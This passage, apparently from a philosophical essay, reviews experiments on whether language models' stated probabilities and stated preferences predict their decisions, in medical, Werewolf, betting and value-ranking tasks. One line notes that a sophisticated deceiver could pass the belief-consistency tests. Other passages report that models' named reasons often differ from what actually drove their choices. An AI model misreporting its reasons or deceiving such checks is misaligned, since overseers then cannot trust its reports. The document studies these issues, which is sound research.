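The report and the choice might also concern different things. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, discusses Amy, who wants to know whether a package has arrived. A mathematician has told her that it arrived if and only if a certain mathematical claim is true, and she can't tell whether the claim is true. She knows that her evidence settles the matter, so she shouldn't believe that it supports the package's arrival to degree 0.5. But she may reasonably have credence 0.5 that the package arrived. Many philosophers conclude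 that a credence isn't a belief about how strongly the evidence supports something. Lennertz disagrees, and argues that Amy can accept a probability of 0.5 as a guide to action without believing that it is correct.

A model that says "80%" could likewise be estimating how strongly the evidence in its prompt supports a claim, and that estimate might not guide its choices. A researcher could test for this by adapting Amy's case. She would give the model a program too long for it to work through, and tell it that the program prints "1" if the model's code passes and "0" if it fails. If the model says that its evidence settles the question but still bets as though its code had an 80% chance of passing, its judgements about evidence differ from the credence that guides its bets.

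## Inferring one belief from many decisions

An experimenter who doesn't know a model's utilities can't infer its credence from a single choice. But she can ask the model for its credence and check, over many cases, whether its choices fit its answers. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces two such tests that don't assume any particular utilities.

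Such tests would be useful to developers. If a medical chatbot fails to ask a patient follow-up questions, it may be overconfident about the diagnosis, or it may treat questions as a burden on the patient. These faults need different fixes. The chatbot's stated confidence helps developers tell them apart only if it reflects whatever drives its decisions.

### Separate reports and decisions

Yamin and colleagues give the model a description of each patient and ask for the probability of a disease. Then they open a fresh context, give the same description and ask for a diagnosis. They also have each patient's true outcome, which they don't show the model.

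A model that has just written "80%" may choose an action to match that number, which was a concern with Barkan and colleagues' software contracts. That can't happen here, because the decision prompt doesn't include the model's stated probability.

The tests apply to what economists call a perturbed utility maximiser, an agent that pursues its goals but doesn't always take the best action. It sets the probabilities of its possible actions so as to maximise

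(average expected utility of its actions) − C(those probabilities)

The cost C depends only on the agent's choice probabilities, and its form determines how the agent's choices are imperfect. One common form makes the agent follow the logit rule, so with two actions it picks the better one 73% of the time if their expected utilities differ by 1, and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. Another makes the agent reluctant to depart from its habits, which is close to a common way of training chatbots that penalises a model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

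The agent's utilities must depend only on its action and on whether the patient is ill, not on anything else in the description. Otherwise an observer could explain any diagnosis by saying that the agent liked giving that diagnosis to that patient.

### The action should add nothing to the report

In an agent of this kind, a patient's symptoms affect the choice only by affecting the credence. So among patients to whom it gives the same credence, it must diagnose disease equally often in the ill and the healthy:

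P(action | credence, truth) = P(action | credence)

The sufficiency test checks whether a model's reported probability includes all the information about the outcome that its decisions use. Suppose a model reports a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses it in 40 of them. If 20 of those 40 are ill, but only 10 of the other 60, the diagnoses separate the ill from the healthy better than the reports do. The diagnoses must therefore depend on information that the reports leave out.

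A model can pass this test without being calibrated. If 60 of the 100 patients were ill, its reports would be much too low, but it would still pass as long as illness was equally common in both groups. Unusual attitudes to risk can't explain a failure, because an agent that hates losses or exaggerates small probabilities still chooses on the basis of its credence.

Passing is much less informative. An agent would pass if it ignored the patient, reported a random number and chose a diagnosis by tossing a coin. Neither its report nor its diagnosis would contain any information about the patient. Among patients given the same number, the coin would be just as likely to land heads for the ill as for the healthy, so the diagnosis would add nothing to the report.

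### Choices should shift with the report

The monotonicity test checks whether choices move in one direction as the reported probability rises. This is simple when the only options are "ill" and "not ill". Yamin and colleagues also let the model defer, and a sensible doctor defers most when she is unsure, so deferrals may rise and then fall as the probability increases.

They deal with this by giving each action a number d, its utility when the patient is ill minus its utility when the patient is healthy. At credence p, an action's expected utility is its utility for a healthy patient plus p × d. Now compare an agent's mix of actions q at credence p with its mix q′ at a higher credence p′. At p it did at least as well with q as it would have done with q′, and at p′ it did at least as well with q′. When we add these two inequalities, the costs C cancel and leave

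(p′ − p) × (average d under q′ − average d under q) ≥ 0

So the average d of the agent's actions can't fall as its credence rises. The experimenter doesn't know the values of d, but a computer can search for values that fit. In this invented example, deferrals rise and fall while the average climbs steadily:

| Reported probability | Says "not ill" (d = 0) | Defers (d = 0.5) | Says "ill" (d = 1) | Average d |
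|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.1 |
| Middle | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.5 |
| High | 0% | 20% | 80% | 0.9 |

A model's score is the smallest step in this average between neighbouring groups of reports, with the values of d chosen to make that step as large as possible. Here the score is 0.4. A negative score means that no utilities could explain the choices. Because the search allows odd utilities, a model that diagnosed disease less often as its reported probability of disease rose would also pass.

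Yamin and colleagues prove, under slightly looser conditions on C, that an agent passes both tests if and only if it is indistinguishable from some perturbed utility maximiser whose real credences are the reported ones. Any stricter test that uses only the reports, actions and outcomes from one task would therefore have to assume more about the agent. Yamin and colleagues describe a pass as a failure to refute the report, not as proof that the model believes it, and say that a sophisticated deceiver could pass.

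The proof also allows choices to stay the same as the report rises, so it doesn't rule out the coin-tossing agent. That agent is indistinguishable from one that believes its random numbers but prefers tossing coins so strongly that no belief would change its choices.

### Four medical settings

The experiments covered GPT-5 with minimal and with high reasoning effort, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The heart disease cases came from hospital records and the diabetes cases from a large US health survey. For fever and infant crying, a pediatrics expert had built statistical models of how symptoms and causes are related. Each setting had 200 cases, each repeated five times.

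In a statistical test, the action added information about the outcome in all 16 combinations of model and setting. To measure how much, the researchers trained one program to predict the outcome from the reported probability alone, and another from the reported probability and the action. The table gives the reduction in squared error from adding the action, measured on new patients.

| | GPT-5, minimal | GPT-5, high | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
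|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Infant crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |

The improvement was clearly above zero in only half the combinations, including all four for heart disease. It averaged 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek and 15% for Llama. The stronger models' reports therefore captured most of the relevant information, except on heart disease.

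On the monotonicity test, nine of the 16 scores were clearly positive, six were compatible with zero, and one, Llama's score on fever, was clearly negative at −0.011. Llama also had the highest score, 0.266 on infant crying, where its actions contained a good deal of information that its reports left out. A model's reports can therefore change with its choices and still be a poor summary of what those choices depend on. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored zero on both measures for diabetes, but a model that gave nearly every patient the same diagnosis would also score zero.

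A model can fail the sufficiency test because its reports are noisy, even if it isn't withholding information. Reports for the same patient typically varied by about 0.1 between runs. Suppose a model's credence is 0.7 for some patients and 0.5 for an equal number of others, and each report is 0.1 too high or too low. A report of 0.6 could then come from either group. If the model diagnoses disease whenever its credence is above 0.6, the diagnosis shows which group the patient is in, so it adds information to the report even though the model acts only on its credence.

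Recalibrating the reports didn't remove the failures. That isn't surprising, since recalibration only relabels the reports and can't put back information that they lack.

The decisions were also rather like reports. The prompt asked whether the model could decide if the patient was likely to have the disease, and what it would decide if it had to. The answer had no consequences, so a model could treat it as another question about probability.

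The researchers also told the models that their reports would be scored by squared error. This changed GPT-5's and DeepSeek's reports by about as much as asking again did. Llama's reports changed by about 0.22, more than twice their usual variation between runs, which is some evidence against the idea that it was reporting a fixed credence.

Models whose reports fitted their decisions weren't reliably more coherent. Coherence requires that learning a further fact about a patient, such as weight, leave a model's probability of disease unchanged on average, and the researchers tested whether it did. The average change was typically much larger for the models than for a simple statistical predictor, and no model was consistently the most coherent.

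### One hidden belief for each case

If a single report is a noisy reading of a belief, many different answers about the same case should give a better one. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, build on this idea, and treat the belief as a hidden number that every answer reflects imperfectly. Their method has five steps:

1. Collect 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the unknown is whether a patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second, it is whether a player is secretly a werewolf in Werewolf, a party game of bluffing and deduction. In the third, it is which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average response.
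2. Ask a language model 16 questions about each case, each in its own prompt.
3. Assume that a single hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 answers to a case.
4. Use some of the cases to estimate how each answer depends on z.
5. In new cases, infer z from some of the answers and use it to predict the others.

Three of the questions are about likelihood. One asks for a numerical probability and two offer five options, such as "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision. One is a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient or vote to eliminate the player. The other 12 present four decision thresholds in three ways each. For the kidney patient, one matched triplet is:

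| Framing | Credence 0.4 | Credence 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Screen if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% | 0.4 is above the threshold, so screen | 0.3 is below it, so don't screen |
| A bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 if not | 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2, so accept | 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, so decline |
| Missing the disease costs twice as much as screening a healthy patient | Screening costs 0.6 on average and not screening costs 0.8, so screen | Screening costs 0.7 and not screening costs 0.6, so don't screen |

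An agent that maximises expected value should say yes to all three when its credence is above 1/(2 + 1), or about 33%, and no to all three when it is below. The other triplets replace the 2 with 4, 9 or 19, so their thresholds are 20%, 10% and 5%.

### The choice equation

Smolin and Wilder relate each decision to z through the logarithm of the odds, logit(z) = ln[z/(1 − z)]. This is zero when z is 0.5, negative below that and positive above it. The probability of a yes to question j satisfies

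logit P(yes) = α(j) + β(j) × logit(z)

They require β to be positive, so a higher z always makes a yes more likely. This builds in the monotonicity condition. The model is as likely to say yes as no when logit(z) = −α/β, and that value of z is its threshold for the question.

Suppose the threshold is one third. If β is 2, the probability of a yes is 20% at z = 0.2 and 80% at z = 0.5. If β is 10, the probabilities are 0.1% and 99.9%, so the model behaves almost exactly like an agent with a fixed threshold.

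A separate equation treats the stated probability as a noisy reading whose average is z. The equations also treat the 16 answers as independent given z. This is a strong assumption, because it means that any correlation among the answers across cases must come from z.

### Predicting the hidden answers

Smolin and Wilder tested nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, a recent OpenAI model. The researchers used the three answers about likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, and vice versa.

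For the most capable models, the predictions put pairs of cases in the right order 80% to 95% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The predictions also accounted for about 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Both figures were much lower for weaker models, and they generally rose with a model's overall ability. (Llama 3.1 70B gave a full set of readable answers in only 63% of the Werewolf cases, and the researchers dropped the rest, so its results there cover the cases where it kept to the format.)

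They then gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, to test whether a second belief or attitude also affected the decisions. The predictions hardly changed. This counts against a second attitude that varies from case to case, such as a reluctance to screen the elderly. But it can't rule out a general dislike of screening, because α would absorb any preference that stayed the same across cases.

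They also applied the sufficiency test of Yamin and colleagues to the inferred z. For highly capable models, decisions added little information about the truth once z was known, less than 5% on a relative measure. This gives only modest support to the suggestion that noise in single reports causes some of the failures, because the researchers inferred z partly from the decisions they were testing and used different models and tasks.

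### New framings and new domains

These predictions still depend on having seen earlier examples of each question. A statistical model could learn from the examples that two answers go together without the question's meaning playing any part. To make the meaning matter, Smolin and Wilder gave all 12 framed decisions the same α and β and added the threshold τ implied by each instruction:

logit P(yes) = α + β × [logit(z) − logit(τ)]

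They estimated α and β from two framings and predicted choices in the third. For example, they used a model's responses to thresholds and error costs to predict its bets. They also estimated the equation in two domains and applied it to the third, and then changed framing and domain together.

For the most capable models, the predictions separated yes from no answers almost perfectly in all three tests and accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variation. The predictions were much less accurate for weaker models. The pattern was similar when the researchers inferred z from the likelihood answers alone, though the predictions accounted for less of the variation when Werewolf was the new domain.

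Decisions about a kidney patient and decisions about a suspected werewolf share only the probability of a yes-or-no claim and the stakes attached to it, yet an equation fitted to one set also predicts the other. This is the best evidence in the study that z works like a credence.

### How much one stated probability captures

Asking 16 questions about every case takes a lot of work, so Smolin and Wilder checked how well the stated probability does alone. They measured how often it ordered pairs of cases correctly and how often all the other answers combined did. They then subtracted the 50% expected from guessing from both figures and divided the first by the second. For example, if the stated probability alone orders 87% of pairs correctly and the other answers order 90%, the stated probability captures 37 ÷ 40, or 92.5%, of the other answers' performance above guessing.

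The share was over 90% for the best models and considerably lower for weak ones. Even the weak models' full set of answers predicted their decisions less well.

Keeling and Street complained that nobody had shown why a model's reports should track its credences. Smolin and Wilder showed that, for these models and tasks, a plain request for a probability gives a good indication of what the model will do, but they didn't explain why. Their result differs sharply from what Pal and colleagues found when they offered an earlier generation of models bets against a market price. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because all of Smolin and Wilder's questions asked the model to write out its reasoning first.

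### When the same choice is called a bet

A model's stated probabilities can rank cases well even if the model applies the wrong threshold. Smolin and Wilder therefore compared three models' fitted thresholds with those implied by the instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's thresholds were closest to the instructed values, and it responded similarly to all three framings. Qwen3 32B's thresholds were further off, and Gemma 3 4B's were further still. The weaker models also had different thresholds for equivalent questions, and often needed a higher z to say yes when the question described a bet.

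A dislike of gambling would have this effect. A model with a credence of 0.37 might follow an instruction to screen at 33.3% but turn down the equivalent bet. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether such shifts are irrational and mention risk aversion as a possible explanation.

They are less sure what the weaker models' behaviour means. At one point they suggest even these models have degrees of belief, though not necessarily as probabilities. Elsewhere they say early language models are not necessarily worth describing as believers. The results fit a view between these two, since the weaker models' answers vary together, but only loosely.

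### The scale of the hidden number

The thresholds depend on treating the stated probability as correct on average. The decisions alone can't fix the scale of z, because adding a constant c to logit(z) in every case makes no difference if α changes to compensate:

α + β × logit(z) = (α − βc) + β × [logit(z) + c]

Suppose a model says 50% whenever its credence is one third, and accepts the 2-to-1 bet exactly when its credence reaches one third. The method will set z to 0.5 in those cases and estimate the threshold as 0.5. The model would then look cautious because it overstated its confidence, as with Barkan and colleagues' contracts.

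An overstated report would raise the fitted thresholds for bets, error costs and explicit thresholds together, so it wouldn't affect comparisons between framings. The evidence that calling a choice a bet changes weaker models' decisions is therefore fairly secure, though the evidence about where each threshold lies is not. When a model's fitted thresholds match its instructions in every framing, as GPT-5.6 Terra's nearly did, the simplest explanation is that its reports and decisions use the same scale.

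### Belief, useful description or skill

Smolin and Wilder concede that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models believe anything. They claim only that belief is a useful abstraction for predicting what capable models do. That may settle the question for interpretationists, who identify beliefs with whatever best explains behaviour. Others will want more, and Wilder agrees in his essay that prediction alone isn't enough, because a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs. He says that we must be able to predict it by treating it as at least somewhat rational.

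Even that condition may be too easy to meet in a narrow task. A kidney-risk calculator with a rule for each of the 16 questions would meet it, since a single hidden number, the calculated risk, would predict all its answers. Like the spam filter, the calculator differs from a language model mainly in breadth, because a language model can also answer questions that nobody wrote a rule for, such as one about werewolves.

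A more serious alternative is that the experiments measure skill at following instructions. Twelve of the 13 decisions came with a threshold or payoffs, and the model could write out its reasoning before answering. For example, it could estimate the risk at 15%, compare this with a stated threshold of 10% and choose to screen. More capable models will do this more reliably, so their better results may reflect better arithmetic and closer attention to instructions, even if their estimates are no firmer than those of weaker models.

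Training can improve this skill. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) studied six small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. Before training, the models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and changed those probabilities when the prompt mentioned payoffs. The researchers asked each model for its probabilities without mentioning payoffs, averaged five answers for each case, and trained the model to keep to that average and choose the action it implied. They used 20 datasets, five pairs of error costs and eight ways of describing each decision.

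The training never told the models what had really happened in any of the cases, but their decisions became much more coherent. In many situations, the improvement carried over to subjects and descriptions that the researchers had left out of the training. A small model can therefore have usable estimates and still choose incoherently because it hasn't learnt to apply them, so incoherent choices are weak evidence that a model has no beliefs.

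Coherent choices after training are harder to interpret, because the training may have either revealed a credence or created one.

Knowing when a decision is possible seems to be a separate skill from making the decision. The researchers replaced one or both error costs in some prompts with irrelevant sentences of the same length. A coherent model should then state its probability, say which costs are missing and decline to choose. Models trained on this task learnt to spot the missing costs, but made worse decisions when the prompt was complete. For five of the six models, the best results came from using one trained model to spot missing costs and another to make the decisions.

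The plain decisions in Smolin and Wilder's study are less open to the objection about instructions, because the prompts gave no threshold or payoffs. As z rose, the strongest models switched from no to yes over a fairly narrow range, as an agent with its own threshold would. But each domain had only one such decision. A better test would use choices that a model makes in the course of other work. For instance, an agent managing a clinic on a limited budget would have to decide which patients to send for a kidney test, with no mention of probabilities in the prompt. If z predicted those choices too, skill at following stated rules would be a much less convincing explanation.

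### Limits of single yes-or-no decisions

In all these experiments, a model makes one decision at a time about one unknown, and in Smolin and Wilder's study the unknown is always a yes-or-no question. Smolin and Wilder say future work should go beyond such single-shot problems. With several possible diagnoses, one number per case would not be enough to describe a belief, because two doctors can agree on the chance of kidney disease and disagree about what else might be wrong.

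A single number per case also doesn't show how a model's beliefs fit together. A person who comes to believe that a patient has kidney disease will usually change her mind about his blood pressure and which drugs are safe for him. A separate z for each claim could predict the model's decisions about all three claims and still give the model an impossible combination of credences.

The method works best when z stays the same while the experimenter collects the answers. In longer tasks, however, an agent should change its credence as it learns more about the case. Even without new evidence, z may change, since Smolin and Wilder found in a separate branching experiment that the reasoning a model happens to write can shift its later reports.

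## When preferences change with context: what happens to the measured belief

Suppose a language model has credence 0.6 that a package will arrive today, and an experimenter offers it a bet that pays $1 if the package arrives and loses $1 if it doesn't. In one prompt, the model is playing a party game, and losing a dollar matters to it as much as winning one. Its decision threshold is 0.5, so it accepts. In another prompt, it is managing a client's savings, and losing a dollar matters twice as much as winning one. The bet is now worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2 to it. Its threshold has risen to two thirds, so it refuses.

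An observer who assumes that gains and losses always matter equally will interpret the refusal as a sign of lower credence. In the savings prompt, the model's fair odds are a $1.33 win for each dollar risked, because 0.6 × 1.33 = 0.4 × 2. Its betting quotient is therefore 1 ÷ 2.33, or about 0.43. The observer takes this as the model's credence and concludes that it believes the package probably won't arrive. But its credence was 0.6 in both prompts, and only its preferences changed.

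In general, if losses matter w times as much as gains, an agent with credence p appears to have credence

p ÷ [p + w(1 − p)]

This amounts to dividing the agent's odds by w. Here the odds in favour of the package arriving fall from 3:2 to 3:4.

The observer could catch her mistake by also pricing the opposite bet. The model's credence that the package won't arrive is 0.4, but in the savings prompt it appears to be 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.25. The measured credences that the package will and won't arrive then add up to only 0.68 instead of 1. If the model had really become less confident that the package would arrive, the second figure would have risen from 0.4 to 0.57.

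### Noise, framing, cycles and gaps

A noisy chooser has steady preferences but doesn't always act on them. It breaks Savage's axioms because it may accept a bet on one run and decline the same bet on the next. If its errors are equally likely in both directions, an observer can still find its credence from the odds at which it accepts half the time. Errors that are more likely in one direction bias this estimate. Suppose a model refuses one bet in five whatever the terms. To accept half of all bets at some odds, it must accept 62.5% of the rest, so those odds are better than the ones it finds fair.

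In a stable framing effect, an agent is consistent within each wording but not between them, as in the package example. Savage's theorem can still apply to each prompt separately. Because it derives credences and utilities together, it would give a credence of 0.6 for both prompts, with a heavier weight on losses in the savings prompt (assuming that a dollar is worth the same whether or not the package arrives). The error comes from using the utilities from one prompt to interpret choices in the other. If the observer pools the choices without recording the prompts, the model looks noisy, since it accepts half of all even bets on claims to which it gives a credence between 0.5 and 0.67. Repeating each prompt word for word would show that the variation isn't random.

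Intransitive preferences form a cycle. Suppose a model prefers a ticket that pays $10 if the package arrives to a ticket with a 50% chance of $10, prefers the 50% ticket to $4 in cash, and prefers the cash to the package ticket. Comparing the tickets directly suggests a credence above 0.5 that the package will arrive, while comparing each ticket with the cash suggests one below 0.5. No utility function can represent this cycle, and the inferred credence depends on which comparisons the experimenter makes.

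A preference can also be missing, which is different from indifference. If an agent is indifferent between two tickets, adding a dollar to one prize should make it prefer that ticket, but an agent with no preference may still be unable to choose. Savage's theorem doesn't apply to such an agent because it requires a ranking of any two acts. If the experimenter demands an answer, the model will name one ticket, perhaps because it was presented first, and she will calculate a credence from an arbitrary choice.

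### Preferences in general and in particular cases

In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) compared the principles that models endorse with the choices they make in specific scenarios. They wrote 23 general questions about morality, risk, fairness and other subjects, and gave the models ten paraphrases of each. They recorded how often the models' choices in related scenarios followed the same principle. They ran each prompt in a separate session.

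The average gap between how often a model endorsed a principle and how often it followed that principle was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On the six questions about risk, the average was 0.466 for GPT-4.1 and 0.260 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On one of these, GPT-4.1 endorsed the principle in every paraphrase but never followed it in the scenarios, which is a gap of 1. An experimenter who used GPT-4.1's stated attitude to risk to convert its bets into credences could therefore get credences that are badly wrong.

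However, many of the gaps don't show inconsistency. One general question was whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. In one scenario, a car had to hit two people to save five. Someone could accept the first sacrifice and reject the second without changing her principles. In another case, a model that opposed gender stereotypes had to choose between "she" and "he" for a nurse. It might choose "she" because most nurses are women, and the choice would then reflect a credence rather than a preference.

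Forcing a model to choose may also hide that it has no preference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models compared pairs of 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, in the abstract, and then chose between actions that served different values in 3,000 detailed dilemmas. The researchers ranked each model's values by each method and measured how well the two rankings agreed, with +1 for perfect agreement.

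In the abstract comparisons, models gave a neutral answer between 48.2% and 100% of the time. What this did to the agreement depended on where the researchers allowed it:

| Abstract comparisons | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Forced choice | Varied widely; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced choice | Higher across models; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
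| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement in the middle row suggests that the models have some firm priorities, which get mixed with arbitrary answers when the models are forced to choose. The collapse in the last row is weaker evidence that these priorities conflict with behaviour, because Mahajan and colleagues excluded neutral answers from the rankings, leaving few choices to compare for many models.

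A neutral answer doesn't always mean that a model lacks a preference. "Depends" is a sensible reply when a model is asked whether truthfulness matters more than privacy. It is harder to defend in a detailed dilemma, but the rate of neutral answers to dilemmas varied greatly between model families. Some Mistral models were neutral in nearly every dilemma, while Llama models mostly chose a side. Developers may have trained some models not to take sides, whatever preferences the models have.

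Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own ranking of values into its instructions before giving it the dilemmas. This rarely brought the model's choices closer to the ranking, and it made the Claude models less consistent. An experimenter therefore can't count on stabilising a model's preferences by stating them in the prompt.

### When the order is steady and the sizes are not

Preferences can keep their order while the gaps between them change. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked about that person's willingness to pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In one kind of question, the model stated the highest price the person would pay for an item. In the other, it was given two priced offers and stated how much the price of one would have to change to make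 the person indifferent between them.

The two kinds of answer should match. Suppose a model gives $400 as the most the person would pay for flight A, which costs $300, and $350 as the most they would pay for flight B, which costs $280. Flight A is a better deal by $30, so B's price should need to fall by $30 to make the deals equal. If the model's direct answer for that price drop is $60, the two answers differ by $30.

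Ford and colleagues asked 300 questions 15 times each, so they could separate random variation from disagreement that persists on average. They then looked for the utilities that best fitted all the averages, letting every item have any dollar value. For every model, they rejected the claim that one set of utilities could fit the averages in all nine groups of questions. The remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of typical prices for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. They also compared the two kinds of question directly for 48 pairs of offers:

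| Model | Pairs with a clear disagreement | Pairs where the preferred offer clearly changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7% | 2.1% |

Qwen had the largest error for hotels. It probably shows fewer clear disagreements because its answers varied more between runs, so its low figures don't mean it is the most consistent.

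These judgements show a weakness in any method that infers a credence from the utilities a model reports. They don't show that the models' own preferences are inconsistent, because they are about someone else's preferences. As with the umbrella, a decision threshold can shift even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose an agent risks something worth $100 to win a prize that it values at $100 when asked one question and $150 when asked another. Its threshold is 0.5 on the first measurement and 0.4 on the second.

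Ford and colleagues point out that human preferences can also be intransitive, but mostly between options of nearly equal value, and that large violations are rare once researchers account for noise. An apparent cycle in a model's choices may likewise come from noise in a few choices between nearly equal options.

### Asking a model what it values

If a model could report what drove its choice, an experimenter could learn its preferences more easily. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether models can do this, using choices between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, safety, durability and patient adherence. The model picked an option and named the attribute it said had mattered most.

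For each of four model families, with and without extended reasoning, the researchers used 400 problems to estimate the weight of each attribute in the choices. These weights predicted 80.4% of the choices on 100 new problems. A rule that ignored the wording could have done only slightly better, matching about 84% of single choices at most, because two runs on versions of the same problem gave the same choice only about 73% of the time.

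The models' explanations fitted less well. The attribute they named had the greatest estimated influence in only 61.0% of cases. Some, but not all, of the mismatches were close calls between two attributes. In 314 cases where the two differed, removing the attribute with the greatest estimated influence from the prompt changed the choice 59.2% of the time, and removing the named attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. The models weren't naming attributes at random, since they named an irrelevant one, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, in at most 0.3% of cases.

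An observer can estimate these models' preferences from many choices, but asking the models to state them is less reliable. Freedman and Toni describe the preferences as probabilistic and local. Their experiment doesn't show that a weight estimated for drugs in one prompt would also apply to a bet about a package in another.

### Modelling the noise and cancelling the preferences

Smolin and Wilder also estimated preferences from many noisy choices, and found separate decision thresholds for bets, error costs and explicit instructions. Their approach works when researchers know which framing each choice belongs to and the belief stays the same across framings. If the belief might change too, the choices alone can't distinguish a change in belief from a change in preferences. For example, doubling the weight on losses halves the agent's apparent odds for every claim, but so would a prompt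 that halved its actual odds. To tell these apart, researchers need further evidence, such as the probability the agent states in each framing or its price for the opposite bet.

A lottery comparison doesn't require an estimate of the weight on losses, because neither ticket can lose money. The model should switch tickets at a known chance of 0.6 in both the party game and the savings prompt. But framing can still affect the choice if the wording makes one ticket look like an investment and the other like gambling. The method also fails if the model lacks the preference needed to produce a switching point.

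### A range of credences

When preferences are missing, an agent's confidence may be better described as a range. Defenders of imprecise credences think that evidence is sometimes too limited to support a single number. Someone might have credence 0.5 that a fair coin will land heads, but only a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for a bent coin that she has never seen tossed. Such a range is different from an observer's uncertainty about a precise credence. If a model has taken only a few bets, its credence may be exactly 0.6 even though the observer can say only that it is between 0.5 and 0.7.

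Under one common rule, an agent with a range of credences takes a bet only if the bet is favourable at every credence in the range. If the range for the package is 0.43 to 0.75, the agent will pay at most $0.43 for a ticket that returns $1 if the package arrives, and will sell such a ticket only for $0.75 or more. At prices in between, it will neither buy nor sell.

A gap between buying and selling prices doesn't prove that a model's credence is imprecise. A model with a precise credence of 0.6 that gives losses double weight would set the same prices as a model with a credence range of 0.43 to 0.75. A lottery comparison could help tell them apart, by having each model choose between a ticket that pays if the claim is true and one that pays with a known chance. The model with the precise credence would switch tickets when the known chance reached 0.6. The model with the range might have no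 preference at any known chance between 0.43 and 0.75, even if the experimenter made one prize slightly larger.

Ranges are less suitable for stable framing effects. Someone who measured 0.6 in the party game and 0.43 in the savings prompt could report a range from 0.43 to 0.6, but they couldn't use it to predict whether the model takes an even bet. They could predict that exactly if they knew the prompt. And if every rewording widens the range, it may end up covering almost everything from 0 to 1 and be useless for prediction.

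### Preferences over descriptions

The savings prompt may offer a different bet, because an agent may care about what kind of act it is performing as well as how much money changes hands. *From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) reviews many experiments in which people given the same payoffs chose differently when the wording changed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other can turn the offer down, leaving both with nothing. People were more likely to turn it down when the instructions called this "rejecting the proposer's offer" than when they called it "reducing the proposer's payoff". Capraro and colleagues argue that economists need utility functions that depend on how people describe their actions.

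Wording can affect beliefs as well. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate, and either can gain by betraying the other. More people cooperate when the experimenter calls it "the community game" than when she calls it "the Wall Street game". The community name may make cooperation seem more fitting, or make each player more confident that the other will cooperate. In the dictator game, one player decides how much money to give to another, who has no choice. The first player has no move to predict, so an effect of wording there is better evidence of a change in preference.

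In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) build descriptions into the foundations of decision theory. Their agent ranks instructions such as "make it true that the minimum wage is $15" and "if the economy is healthy, do this, otherwise do that", rather than Savage's acts. They prove that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, a theorist can construct states, credences and utilities on which the agent maximises expected utility.

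An instruction like the one about the minimum wage leaves many details unspecified, including what happens to employment, so the proof also constructs a rule for filling them in. The agent acts as though the instruction would lead to the closest state in which the sentence is true, where closeness depends on how the agent sees the world. Two agents with the same credences and utilities could still rank the instructions differently, because they fill in the details differently.

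The theory can accommodate some framing effects. An agent may favour a law that every citizen must be paid at least $15 an hour and oppose one that every business owner must pay at least $15 an hour, even if an observer regards the two as equivalent. The theory allows this only if the two count as separate sentences in the agent's language. If the language makes them logically equivalent, the axioms require the agent to be indifferent between them. The theory therefore poorly fits a model that can explain why two descriptions are equivalent but still responds to them differently.

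Accommodating descriptions in this way leaves the credences almost completely undetermined. In Bjorndahl and Halpern's proof, the agent's choices fix only the product of a state's probability and the utility of the outcome in that state. If that product is 3 for rain, the credence could be 0.6 with a utility of 5, or 0.3 with a utility of 10. The theorist can choose any probabilities that give some weight to every complete description of the world, then adjust the utilities to match. This is an extreme form of the problem of state-dependent utility. The proof shows that an agent who cares about wording can still be orderly, but it gives an observer no way to measure the agent's confidence. It also assumes that the agent can rank any two instructions, so it doesn't help with missing preferences.

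### Which entity has the belief

If a model chooses differently in two conversations, an observer can also attribute the choices to different agents. The party-game player and the savings manager would each have credence 0.6 and their own steady preferences. This removes the inconsistency, but the observer then has to work out separate utilities for each agent.

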